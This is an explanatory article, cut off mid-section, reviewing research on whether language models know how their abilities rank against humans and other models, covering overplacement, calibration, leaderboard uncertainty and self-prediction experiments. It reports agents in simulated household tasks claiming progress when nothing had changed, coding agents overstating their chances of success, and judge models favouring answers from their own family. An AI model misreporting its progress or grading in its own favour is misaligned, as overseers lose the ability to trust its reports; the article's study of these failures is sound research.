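# Do AI systems know how their abilities rank against humans and other models?

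## What it means for a model to know its rank

A language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text and produces text, code or actions in reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, for instance to search the web or to run and correct a program. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When no simple rule can score an answer, as with an essay or advice, they often use another language model, called a judge model, to grade it.

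To know its rank, a model would have to know how its abilities compare with those of other models or people on the same tasks. Knowing its own score is not enough, because a score of 60 out of 100 may be the best in one group and the worst in another. Rank matters when a model chooses between doing a task and handing it over, because the better choice depends on who is more likely to succeed. A model can judge its own chances well and still be badly wrong about the other party's. A model's view of its rank also matters to the people in charge if they let it influence which work they give the model and whose checking they trust.

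### Estimating a score and estimating a place

Psychologists studied this kind of self-knowledge in people long before anyone could put the question to a machine. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated errors that earlier researchers had often treated as interchangeable. Overestimation is believing one's own performance to be better than it is. Overplacement is believing one's standing relative to others to be better than it is, and underplacement is the reverse. They calculated it like this:

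overplacement = (estimated own score − estimated score of others) − (actual own score − actual score of others)

Subtracting the second bracket accounts for real differences in scores, so a student who correctly thinks she beat the class by ten points has an overplacement of zero.

Suppose a model predicts that it will score 75 out of 100 on a benchmark and that its peers will average 80. It then scores 60, and its peers average 50. The model has overestimated itself by 75 − 60 = 15 points. Its overplacement is (75 − 80) − (60 − 50) = −15, so it has also underplaced itself by 15 points. Both can be true because overplacement equals the error about oneself minus the error about others, and the model overestimated its peers by 30 points. If it delegated work based on these predictions, it would pass tasks to peers that do them worse.

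People routinely make this pair of errors. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants six easy, six medium and six hard trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for accurate estimates.

| Quiz | Actual own score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
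|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but wrongly thought that others had beaten them. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement (overrating oneself relative to others) was −0.64.

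Moore and Healy's explanation, which doesn't require vanity, is that people have imperfect information about themselves and worse information about everyone else. Suppose someone expects to score 5 on a quiz and learns that she scored 9. The quiz may have been easy, and she may have been skilled or lucky. If she thinks these two factors vary by the same amount, she splits the four extra points evenly between them and guesses that others scored 7. If the quiz was simply easy and the others also scored 9, she has overplaced herself by two points. If she and the others had all scored 1, she would guess 3 for them by the same reasoning and underplace herself by two. When she has only a hunch about her own score, she pulls that estimate towards 5 as well, so she overestimates her score on hard quizzes and underestimates it on easy ones.

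A finding that models are overconfident on difficult tasks does not show that they rate themselves above humans or other models. People who are overconfident on such tasks tend to believe they are worse than others.

The sign of the measure also needs checking in each study. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to three models from 2024 in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, but they subtracted the error about oneself from the error about others, so what they call overplacement is what Moore and Healy call underplacement. The model in the example above would score +15 with their formula and −15 with the original. They also used personas as the "others", telling each model to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and compared its confidence in each role with its accuracy in that role. The models' confidence changed with the role, while their accuracy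 hardly did. This is evidence about stereotypes of expertise, but only weak evidence about beliefs concerning real peers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most researchers who study self-knowledge in models ask the model for its probability of success on each task, which is more detailed than a total score. The model can give this probability before trying the task (in-advance confidence) or after answering (after-the-fact confidence). Researchers want both kinds of confidence to have two properties.

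A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual success rates. For example, it should solve about 80% of the tasks it gives itself an 80% chance of solving. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of tasks with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

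Suppose a model states its chance of success on each of five tasks before trying them. It solves the tasks it gave 90%, 80% and 40%, and fails the ones it gave 60% and 40%. Pairing each success with each failure makes six pairs. The successes at 90% and 80% were both rated above both failures, which gives four points. The success at 40% was rated below the failure at 60%, which gives no points, and level with the failure at 40%, which gives half a point. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

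A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its calibration is almost perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If the same model instead reported 99% confidence on each question it got right and 90% on each it got wrong, its AUROC would be 1. But its average confidence would be about 93% against an accuracy of 30%, so anyone who took the numbers literally would trust it far too much.

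The second fault is easier to repair. Someone with a record of past results can relabel the confidence numbers, reading 99% as "right" and 90% as "wrong". Relabelling that keeps the answers in the same order does not change AUROC, so it cannot help a model whose confidence ranks its answers badly. In Grimbly's measurements on a set of multiple-choice questions, seven models had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 across 16 African languages. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, and recalibration did not raise that share.

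Confidence signals can also be equally well calibrated but differ in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with a signal from the consistency of their behaviour and another from inside the network. Their calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable, at about 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037. But the behavioural signal had more than double the resolution of the verbal one, meaning that its high and low values corresponded to much larger differences in success. These pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is rough.

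Calibration and AUROC compare a model's confidence only with its own results, so a model could be perfect on both and still not know whether its peers solve the same tasks. There is also some doubt about what a stated probability reveals. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) collects evidence that a model can contain, and sometimes use, information about its own errors that its self-assessment cannot access. In one result it cites, stated confidence failed to guide models' decisions to abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found the opposite in its own experiments, where stated confidence strongly predicted models' choices and those choices were roughly rational given that confidence. The disagreement probably depends on the models and the set-up, but it is a good reason to distinguish what a model says about its rank from what it does when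 something depends on that rank.

### The true rank is itself uncertain

Checking a model's belief about its rank requires knowing its true rank, which leaderboards establish less firmly than their numbered rows suggest. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Of the 173 entries, two tied for first at 79.2%, and the next scored 78.8%, a difference of two tasks.

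The researchers tested how much the ranking depended on which tasks were used. They picked roughly 270 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries again, and did this 5,000 times. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third entry in 26%. Each leader placed between first and sixth in at least 80% of the draws. The range was wider lower in the table, where the entries tied for ninth and tenth could plausibly rank anywhere from fifth to twenty-first.

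They then grouped entries into tiers whose ranges share at least one position. The top tier had 13 entries, or 29 if the ranges must cover 99% of the draws. Elsewhere, 12 of 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. On one instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, 19 of 81 models were in the top tier. Halving the expected inflation of the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

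These ranges reflect only the chance involved in which tasks the benchmark contains. They don't account for variation between runs of the same model, or for developers preparing for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that such preparation distorts comparisons between models even when nobody has trained on the test questions. A leaderboard entry can also combine a model with other software. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4.5 Opus appears in both leading entries and again in a three-way tie for fifth, with different agent software and settings.

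A model's rank also depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, and they do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. A model may lead in one subject and trail in another, which an overall rank hides. A fair test of self-knowledge should therefore specify the tasks and compare models with a clear gap between them. Without a clear gap, a model's claim about its rank is hard to check. For example, if the model leading SWE-bench Verified said it was probably fourth, nobody could show that it was wrong.

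### Where a model could learn its rank

Information about a model's rank could in principle come from four sources: text about AI in its training data, a sense of how hard tasks are, its own track record, and a comparison of its outputs with those of humans and other models.

Training data contains a lot about AI systems, including leaderboards, reviews and arguments over which model is best. It cannot contain the finished model's own results, because developers run benchmarks on the finished model only after they have gathered the text and trained the model on it. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the training data cutoff for Claude Fable 5. Information about later events has to reach a model some other way, such as through instructions from its developer. Willison (2026) reproduced part of the standing instructions that Anthropic supplies to Claude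 Opus 5. They tell the model that access to two Anthropic models was suspended in June 2026 and that it has no other knowledge of the event.

Testing a nearly finished model and training it a little further on the results would not fully solve this, because further training changes the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that some narrow self-predictions improved while the behaviour shifted, so that each model partly described its earlier self. A model can thus learn about its predecessors and rivals in some detail from training text, but hardly anything about itself. This is nearly the reverse of the human situation in Moore and Healy's theory, where people know themselves better than they know others, so we should not assume that models will repeat the human pattern of errors.

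What models say about themselves may also come from text that does not describe them. When asked for the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, models gave answers close to 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) suggests a plausible explanation, that the answers are an average of human writing, shaped by later training. It leaves open whether newer models' answers are also partly based on what the systems can do. Some models mistake themselves for others. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several kinds of identity confusion, including models claiming abilities that belong to a different model. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified their maker under adversarial prompts mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A model that mistakes itself for another could recall a ranking correctly but give the other model's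 rank as its own.

A model may predict its own success by recognising that one question is routine and another obscure, without knowing how it compares with other models. This reveals little about its rank, because other models find much the same things hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in a model's capability results across subjects was specific to that model, and the rest was a difficulty signal shared with other models. If one model scores 90 on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones while another scores 80 and 30, both can know which tasks are hard without knowing which model is ahead. The 4% figure concerns which subjects are harder and leaves out any lead that is the same in every subject, so it does not mean that models are equally good.

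The model's own record is better evidence, when it has one. By default a model starts a conversation with no memory of its earlier successes and failures, so someone has to supply a record of them. Blandfort and Pawar gave models such records for several kinds of behaviour, most of them unrelated to ability. The models' predictions of their own behaviour in new conditions then correlated with what they actually did at 0.19, compared with 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation. A separate model that read the same records reached 0.28, so the records were informative, but the models had no advantage in using their own. A record of a model's own results also gives only its score, and ranking it requires the results of others on comparable tasks.

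A model can get evidence of both its own ability and a rival's by comparing their answers. It needs no prior belief about the rival, but it must be able to recognise the better answer, which is hardest on tasks it cannot do itself. It must also grade fairly, and judge models tend to favour answers from their own family, as *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found for most of the pairs it tested. Both models must do the task before their answers can be compared, so the comparison can inform a decision about who should do a task only if someone keeps the results for the next one.

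## How well models predict their own success

In an influential early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reached an optimistic conclusion. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and defined two estimates that later researchers have built on.

P(True) is a form of after-the-fact confidence. The model answers a question, then is given the question again with its answer and labels that answer true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a form of in-advance confidence. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded how often it was right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

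On trivia questions outside the training set, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. The same predictor transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Training it on arithmetic, Python and story completion as well as trivia raised its AUROC on word problems to 0.75. Its estimates on unfamiliar tasks were often poorly calibrated, usually because they were too low.

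Larger models did better on most measures, and their ability to check answers seemed to improve faster than their ability to produce them. Kadavath and colleagues therefore hoped that models could help to supervise themselves and one another, but they found only slight evidence that P(IK) reflected what a particular model knew and not just how hard the question was. They also warned that their results came mainly from models trained only to continue text. Developers train chatbots further to give responses that people prefer. A model with this extra training looked badly calibrated until the researchers rescaled its probabilities. Chatbot users usually can't see a model's probabilities and can only ask it for a number, as most later studies do.

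### Betting on their own code

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports three experiments in which Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks. The first used BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read a task and, without solving it, gave the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. In the prompt, the researchers warned that failing a task it had expected to solve would be a very serious mistake. They then had the model do the task in a separate conversation.

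Despite the warning, every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where AUROC seemed to improve with capability and overconfidence fell steadily. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

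The researchers switched off reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. With reasoning on, a model could have solved the task before reporting its confidence, so the report would not have been a prediction. Switching it off makes the measurement cleaner but less like ordinary use, where people often leave reasoning on.

In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts, one after another, to write a Python function. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost the model $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the task and learned the result. Everything that had happened so far stayed in the conversation.

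If the model's chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

Declining earns nothing, so to maximize expected profit, a model should accept only when its chance of success is above 50%. Overconfidence leads it to accept contracts it should decline. If it estimates its chance at 70% when the true figure is 40%, its estimate implies an average gain of 40 cents, but accepting will lose 20 cents on average.

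The researchers built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slight adjustments for two models released later. They made one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn zero on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. This design makes the models' profits easy to compare, but it removes nearly all the tasks on which the models differ. A model could therefore earn the maximum just by recognizing which tasks are easy or hard for all the models.

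Some models learned from failure much more than others, which hardly learned at all. After a few losses, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts, reaching the ideal acceptance rate of about 50% by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected itself, and all of them still predicted success more than half the time at the ninth contract.

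The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since their AUROC barely rose. Caution alone can help a model that is only modestly good at telling which contracts it can solve. A model offered 100 contracts, half of them solvable, might decline the 50 it is least sure about. If 35 of those are unsolvable, it succeeds on 35 of the 50 it accepts and fails on 15, for a profit of $20 at $1 won or lost per contract. With the same confidence estimates, it would have earned nothing by accepting all 100.

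Barkan and colleagues judged these choices roughly rational because they were consistent. For each amount a model had won or lost so far, the researchers looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They also implied that the models were averse to risk, requiring better than even odds of success before accepting an even bet.

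This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The models wrote their percentage and their decision in the same reply, with the percentage first, so the number may have steered the decision that followed. A demand for better than even odds could also mean that a model discounts its own estimates, especially as the prompt told it to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. And part of the rationality test cannot fail. The researchers inferred how much a model values each level of profit, u(w), by assuming that it is indifferent between accepting and declining at its threshold p:

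p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

They then checked that u(w) rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent. But rearranging the equation shows that each extra dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before. That ratio is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100%, so u(w) always rises and the check could not have failed. The finding that models act consistently on the confidence they state is still useful, because it means that correcting their estimates should improve their decisions.

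### Confidence as the work proceeds

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances better once they have started a task. They gave ten models 499 of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model could use its tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use it estimated again how likely it was to eventually succeed. They turned reasoning on for some models, because these tasks can't be solved just by thinking before the first step.

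All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after the first step. The Sonnet models got better at this early on and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped at first, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

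In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that often requires changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model, the assessor, estimated the chance of success. When estimating before the attempt, the assessor could read the code but not run or change it. When estimating afterwards, it could also see the finished solution. In a further condition, the researchers told the assessor to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate in percentage points, with AUROC in brackets.

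| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 (0.62) | +39 (0.58) | +26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 (0.53) | +55 (0.51) | +40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 (0.64) | +34 (0.55) | +20 (0.64) |

Before attempting the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 99% chance of success on average, so its predictions could show little difference in risk between tasks. After seeing its solutions, it predicted 77%. It succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

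All three models were slightly better at telling their successes from their failures before the attempt than after an ordinary review, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the assessor from what makes the task difficult. On one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. The evidence for a general effect is weak because Gemini succeeded only 22 times and the uncertainty around the AUROC figures is far larger than the differences between them. For Claude, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

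Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three, but slightly more than doubled the cost per task. Lower estimates are useful when most attempts fail, but the instruction could have lowered them simply by making the models more pessimistic about every solution. That seems to be all that happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on solutions that worked and 12 on those that failed. Recalibrating the ordinary estimates against known results cut the calibration error to 0.01, while looking for bugs left it at 0.30. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This would be expected if they were finding real bugs, but with so few tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

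Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the worker was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Confidence fell as the work progressed, whereas in Barkan's experiment it had mostly held steady or risen. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, which was below its true success rate, and it dropped about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. The results may differ because Barkan's models assessed their own work as they did it, while Kaddour's assessors read a separate worker's unfinished attempt with instructions to look for signs of confusion.

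Studies of this kind can also overstate how well an agent predicts its own failures. If hard tasks take more steps, an agent whose confidence just drops with every step will appear to predict which tasks it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore proposes measures that separate real foresight from the effects of task difficulty and the number of steps so far.

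Physical tasks add another problem, because an agent may not notice that an action had no effect. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on household tasks in simulated rooms, giving them pictures and text descriptions of their surroundings. The researchers made some actions fail without an error message and sometimes undid steps that the agent had completed. As the models worked, their forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but their overestimates of how much they had already done grew. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when a completed step was undone.

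### Models compared with people

Overconfidence is common in people too, so these errors alone don't show that models are worse than people at predicting their own success. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. In the two studies about future events (American football results and the Academy Awards), the chatbots' estimates of their own scores were about as accurate as people's or better. Gemini's average prediction was that it would name 6.13 of nine award winners, which matched its actual average.

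In three other studies, participants gave an estimate both before and after the main task, with no feedback in between. In one, participants guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether the true number was above or below a given value.

| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
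| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |

In the sketch recognition task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reported that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

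Who adjusts after doing badly depends on the task and the model. In one trivia study, both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately afterwards, while people's estimates became, if anything, slightly worse. People even thought they had scored below 11, the average score from guessing. In the last study, with trivia about an unnamed university, Haiku's estimates improved again but Sonnet's got worse, and people's improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. When models in Barkan's experiment were told outright that they had failed, the Claude Sonnet models were again among those that changed their behaviour most.

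Someone who chose between Gemini and Sonnet by the trivia scores they predicted for themselves would have picked the one that did worse. Before the main round, Gemini predicted the higher score, but Sonnet got over six more questions right.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found a much larger gap in people's favour. They generated yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, so that answering took some reasoning. People answered 66% correctly and were 70% confident on average. The five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5).

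People's overconfidence disappeared as they became less sure, while that of GPT-4o and o1 grew as their confidence fell. People were right 81% of the time when they were completely sure and 54% of the time when they put their chances at 50%. The two models were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time when fully confident, but their accuracy fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence.

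Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the models are unaware of where their knowledge ends. It may also be that a small drop in the models' stated confidence corresponds to a large drop in accuracy. If so, converting each confidence level to the accuracy it corresponds to would correct much of the error.

In a second experiment, people saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not make them significantly more accurate.

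### Whether weaker models overestimate most

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the same pattern in six models that answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models were more overconfident, and models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python or JavaScript.

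The study's graphs fit that description, but its statistics do not clearly support it. The main correlation between "overestimation" and actual performance is positive (0.775), which would mean that overestimation is greater where performance is better. But the researchers calculated overestimation by subtracting one measure of confidence from another, so it isn't the gap between confidence and performance. The table also gives identical correlations and p-values for the comparisons across languages and across models. With only six models, a rank correlation of 0.775 would not reach the usual 5% significance level, so the very small p-value in the models' row is probably a copying error.

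A more general problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the effect may be only statistical. If three models all state 80% confidence and succeed on 70%, 50% and 30% of tasks, they overestimate by 10, 30 and 50 points. The weakest model overestimates most even though all three gave the same estimate. This could still be bad for users, because a model's stated confidence would barely change with its ability, and they couldn't use it to tell which model is stronger.

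Sun and colleagues found that five models stated very similar confidence despite large differences in accuracy. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, and two small models with about 9 billion parameters on command-line tasks. The models saw only the task description before estimating their chances of success. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

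On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded about 73%, 55% and 42% of the time. Adding the gaps above to these rates gives average predictions of roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. The predictions spanned only 9 points, compared with 31 for the success rates, and Qwen3.5-9B predicted a higher score than Tmax-9B despite doing 13 points worse. The predictions also put these two small models in the wrong order on the harder benchmark. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

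These results, published in October 2026, matter because the other models in this section are mostly older. Barkan's newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour's study dates from February 2026. GLM-5.2 still overestimates itself, but by much less than Kaddour's three models did. This does not show that self-knowledge has improved, because the tasks were different and GLM-5.2 succeeded on far more of them, which left less room for overestimation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), also from October, found that agents were overconfident on average when they predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks. The smallest model was the most overconfident, the medium and large ones were about equal, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The finding about reasoning and Barkan's third experiment suggest that switching reasoning off did not cause the overconfidence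 in the earlier tests.

Small models seem to overestimate themselves more than much stronger ones, but the pattern is less reliable among models closer in ability. Barkan and colleagues found no trend with capability in the GPT or Llama families. In Kaddour's study, Claude succeeded less often than GPT-5.2-Codex but was slightly less overconfident after the attempt.

### Asking about effort or ability

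Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask models about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. The scales covered confidence, the effort the task had taken, the model's ability and understanding, and more emotional matters such as how pleasant the task was. The researchers reversed the effort scale, so that a low effort rating counted as a prediction of success.

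The models' ratings of effort and ability usually separated right from wrong answers better than their confidence ratings did, while emotional ratings helped little. Using each model's best scale instead of confidence raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of several scales after seeing the results. The models also always rated confidence last, which may have affected those ratings. But effort added the most information when the researchers combined it with confidence, so its advantage is probably not just luck.

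Which question best predicts a model's success depends on the task. Questions about effort were most informative for problems that require several steps of reasoning. For recalling facts, questions about ability and confidence were more often the better predictors, which makes sense, since a model can retrieve a wrong date with as little effort as a right one.

The models gave most of these ratings after answering, too late to help them decide whether to attempt the task. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on difficult questions, in which six models first considered their confidence, effort or ability and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 35% right after considering its confidence, 39% after considering effort and 42% after considering all three. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from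 46% with confidence alone to 53% with all three. The GPT model's accuracy was almost the same whichever of these it considered, and Llama 3.3 did slightly worse with effort than with confidence. Gemini 3 Flash declined so rarely that its accuracy hardly changed, although its ratings contained useful information.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, while confidence varied with size only weakly and inconsistently. Effort ratings may therefore contain some information about relative ability that stated confidence lacks. But each model rated only itself, and a 4 from one model may not mean the same as a 4 from another.

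## Whether a model's self-assessment is about itself

A model can predict its own successes better than chance without any information specific to itself, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Estimating this shared difficulty would be enough to do well on most tests of self-prediction, including Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment.

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave models groups of four exam questions, with the answers, and asked them to sort each group from easiest to hardest for themselves. They then had each model answer the questions separately, and ranked the questions first by whether the model was right and then by how much text it needed. The larger models had ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test can't distinguish modest self-knowledge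 from knowledge of which questions are hard for models in general, because a model might have scored just as well by sorting the questions for a different model.

Testing whether a model's self-assessment is about itself requires comparing it with other models. If it is, the model's predictions should match its own results better than they match another model's results. They should also match its own results better than other models' predictions do.

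### One difficulty scale, many thresholds

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made this comparison with 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, contract law, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics. Before a model tried a question, the researchers asked it, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without some helpful material, such as a reference passage or a worked solution. They then checked whether it could. For example, SQuAD is a reading test about Wikipedia passages, and removing the passages made it a test of general knowledge.

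Moran and Whiting define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge its chances on a particular question without attempting it, using information beyond any signal it shares with other models. To look for this ability, they first had to work out how much the models' confidence had in common, which is hard when the answers are only yes or no.

Two models can have the same information about how hard questions are and still disagree about which ones they can answer, because they use different cutoffs. For example, if both rate difficulty identically on a scale from 0 to 100, model A might say it can answer anything below 70 and model B anything below 40. They would then disagree about every question between 40 and 70. If the questions are spread evenly across the scale, the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.53. The tetrachoric correlation is 1, because B never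 says yes to a question where A says no.

The tetrachoric method assumes that each answer depends on a hidden, continuous signal with a bell-shaped distribution, and that a model says yes when the signal passes that model's threshold. How often the model says yes determines the threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden signals that would make them say yes together as often as they did.

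Moran and Whiting calculated this for every pair of models and looked for common factors. One factor accounted for 55% of the variation in the models' signals on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, an exam in academic subjects. They conclude that models judging factual questions share a difficulty scale and differ mainly in their thresholds. That is a fair approximation for general knowledge but a rough one for law, where the largest factor accounted for 36% and the second for 31%. The second factor on SQuAD was also large, at 29%. The researchers attribute part of these second factors to models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to nearly every question, which makes their correlations hard to estimate. The method's assumptions did not hold in mathematics and programming, and the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

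The models' actual results on SQuAD also lay largely along one scale, so sharing a confidence scale is not a fault in itself. But the two scales matched poorly. Questions' positions on them correlated at 0.59, and the correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed, either in confidence or in results. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Some of the fall is automatic, since cutting the ends off any scale weakens a correlation. Even so, the shared confidence scale was of little use on the questions where models differ, which are the ones that matter when choosing a model for a task.

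### When two models disagree

Some variation in confidence remained after accounting for the shared scale. It could have been noise or the private knowledge that Moran and Whiting were looking for. To find out, they took questions that one model predicted it could answer and another predicted it couldn't, and checked whether the confident model did better.

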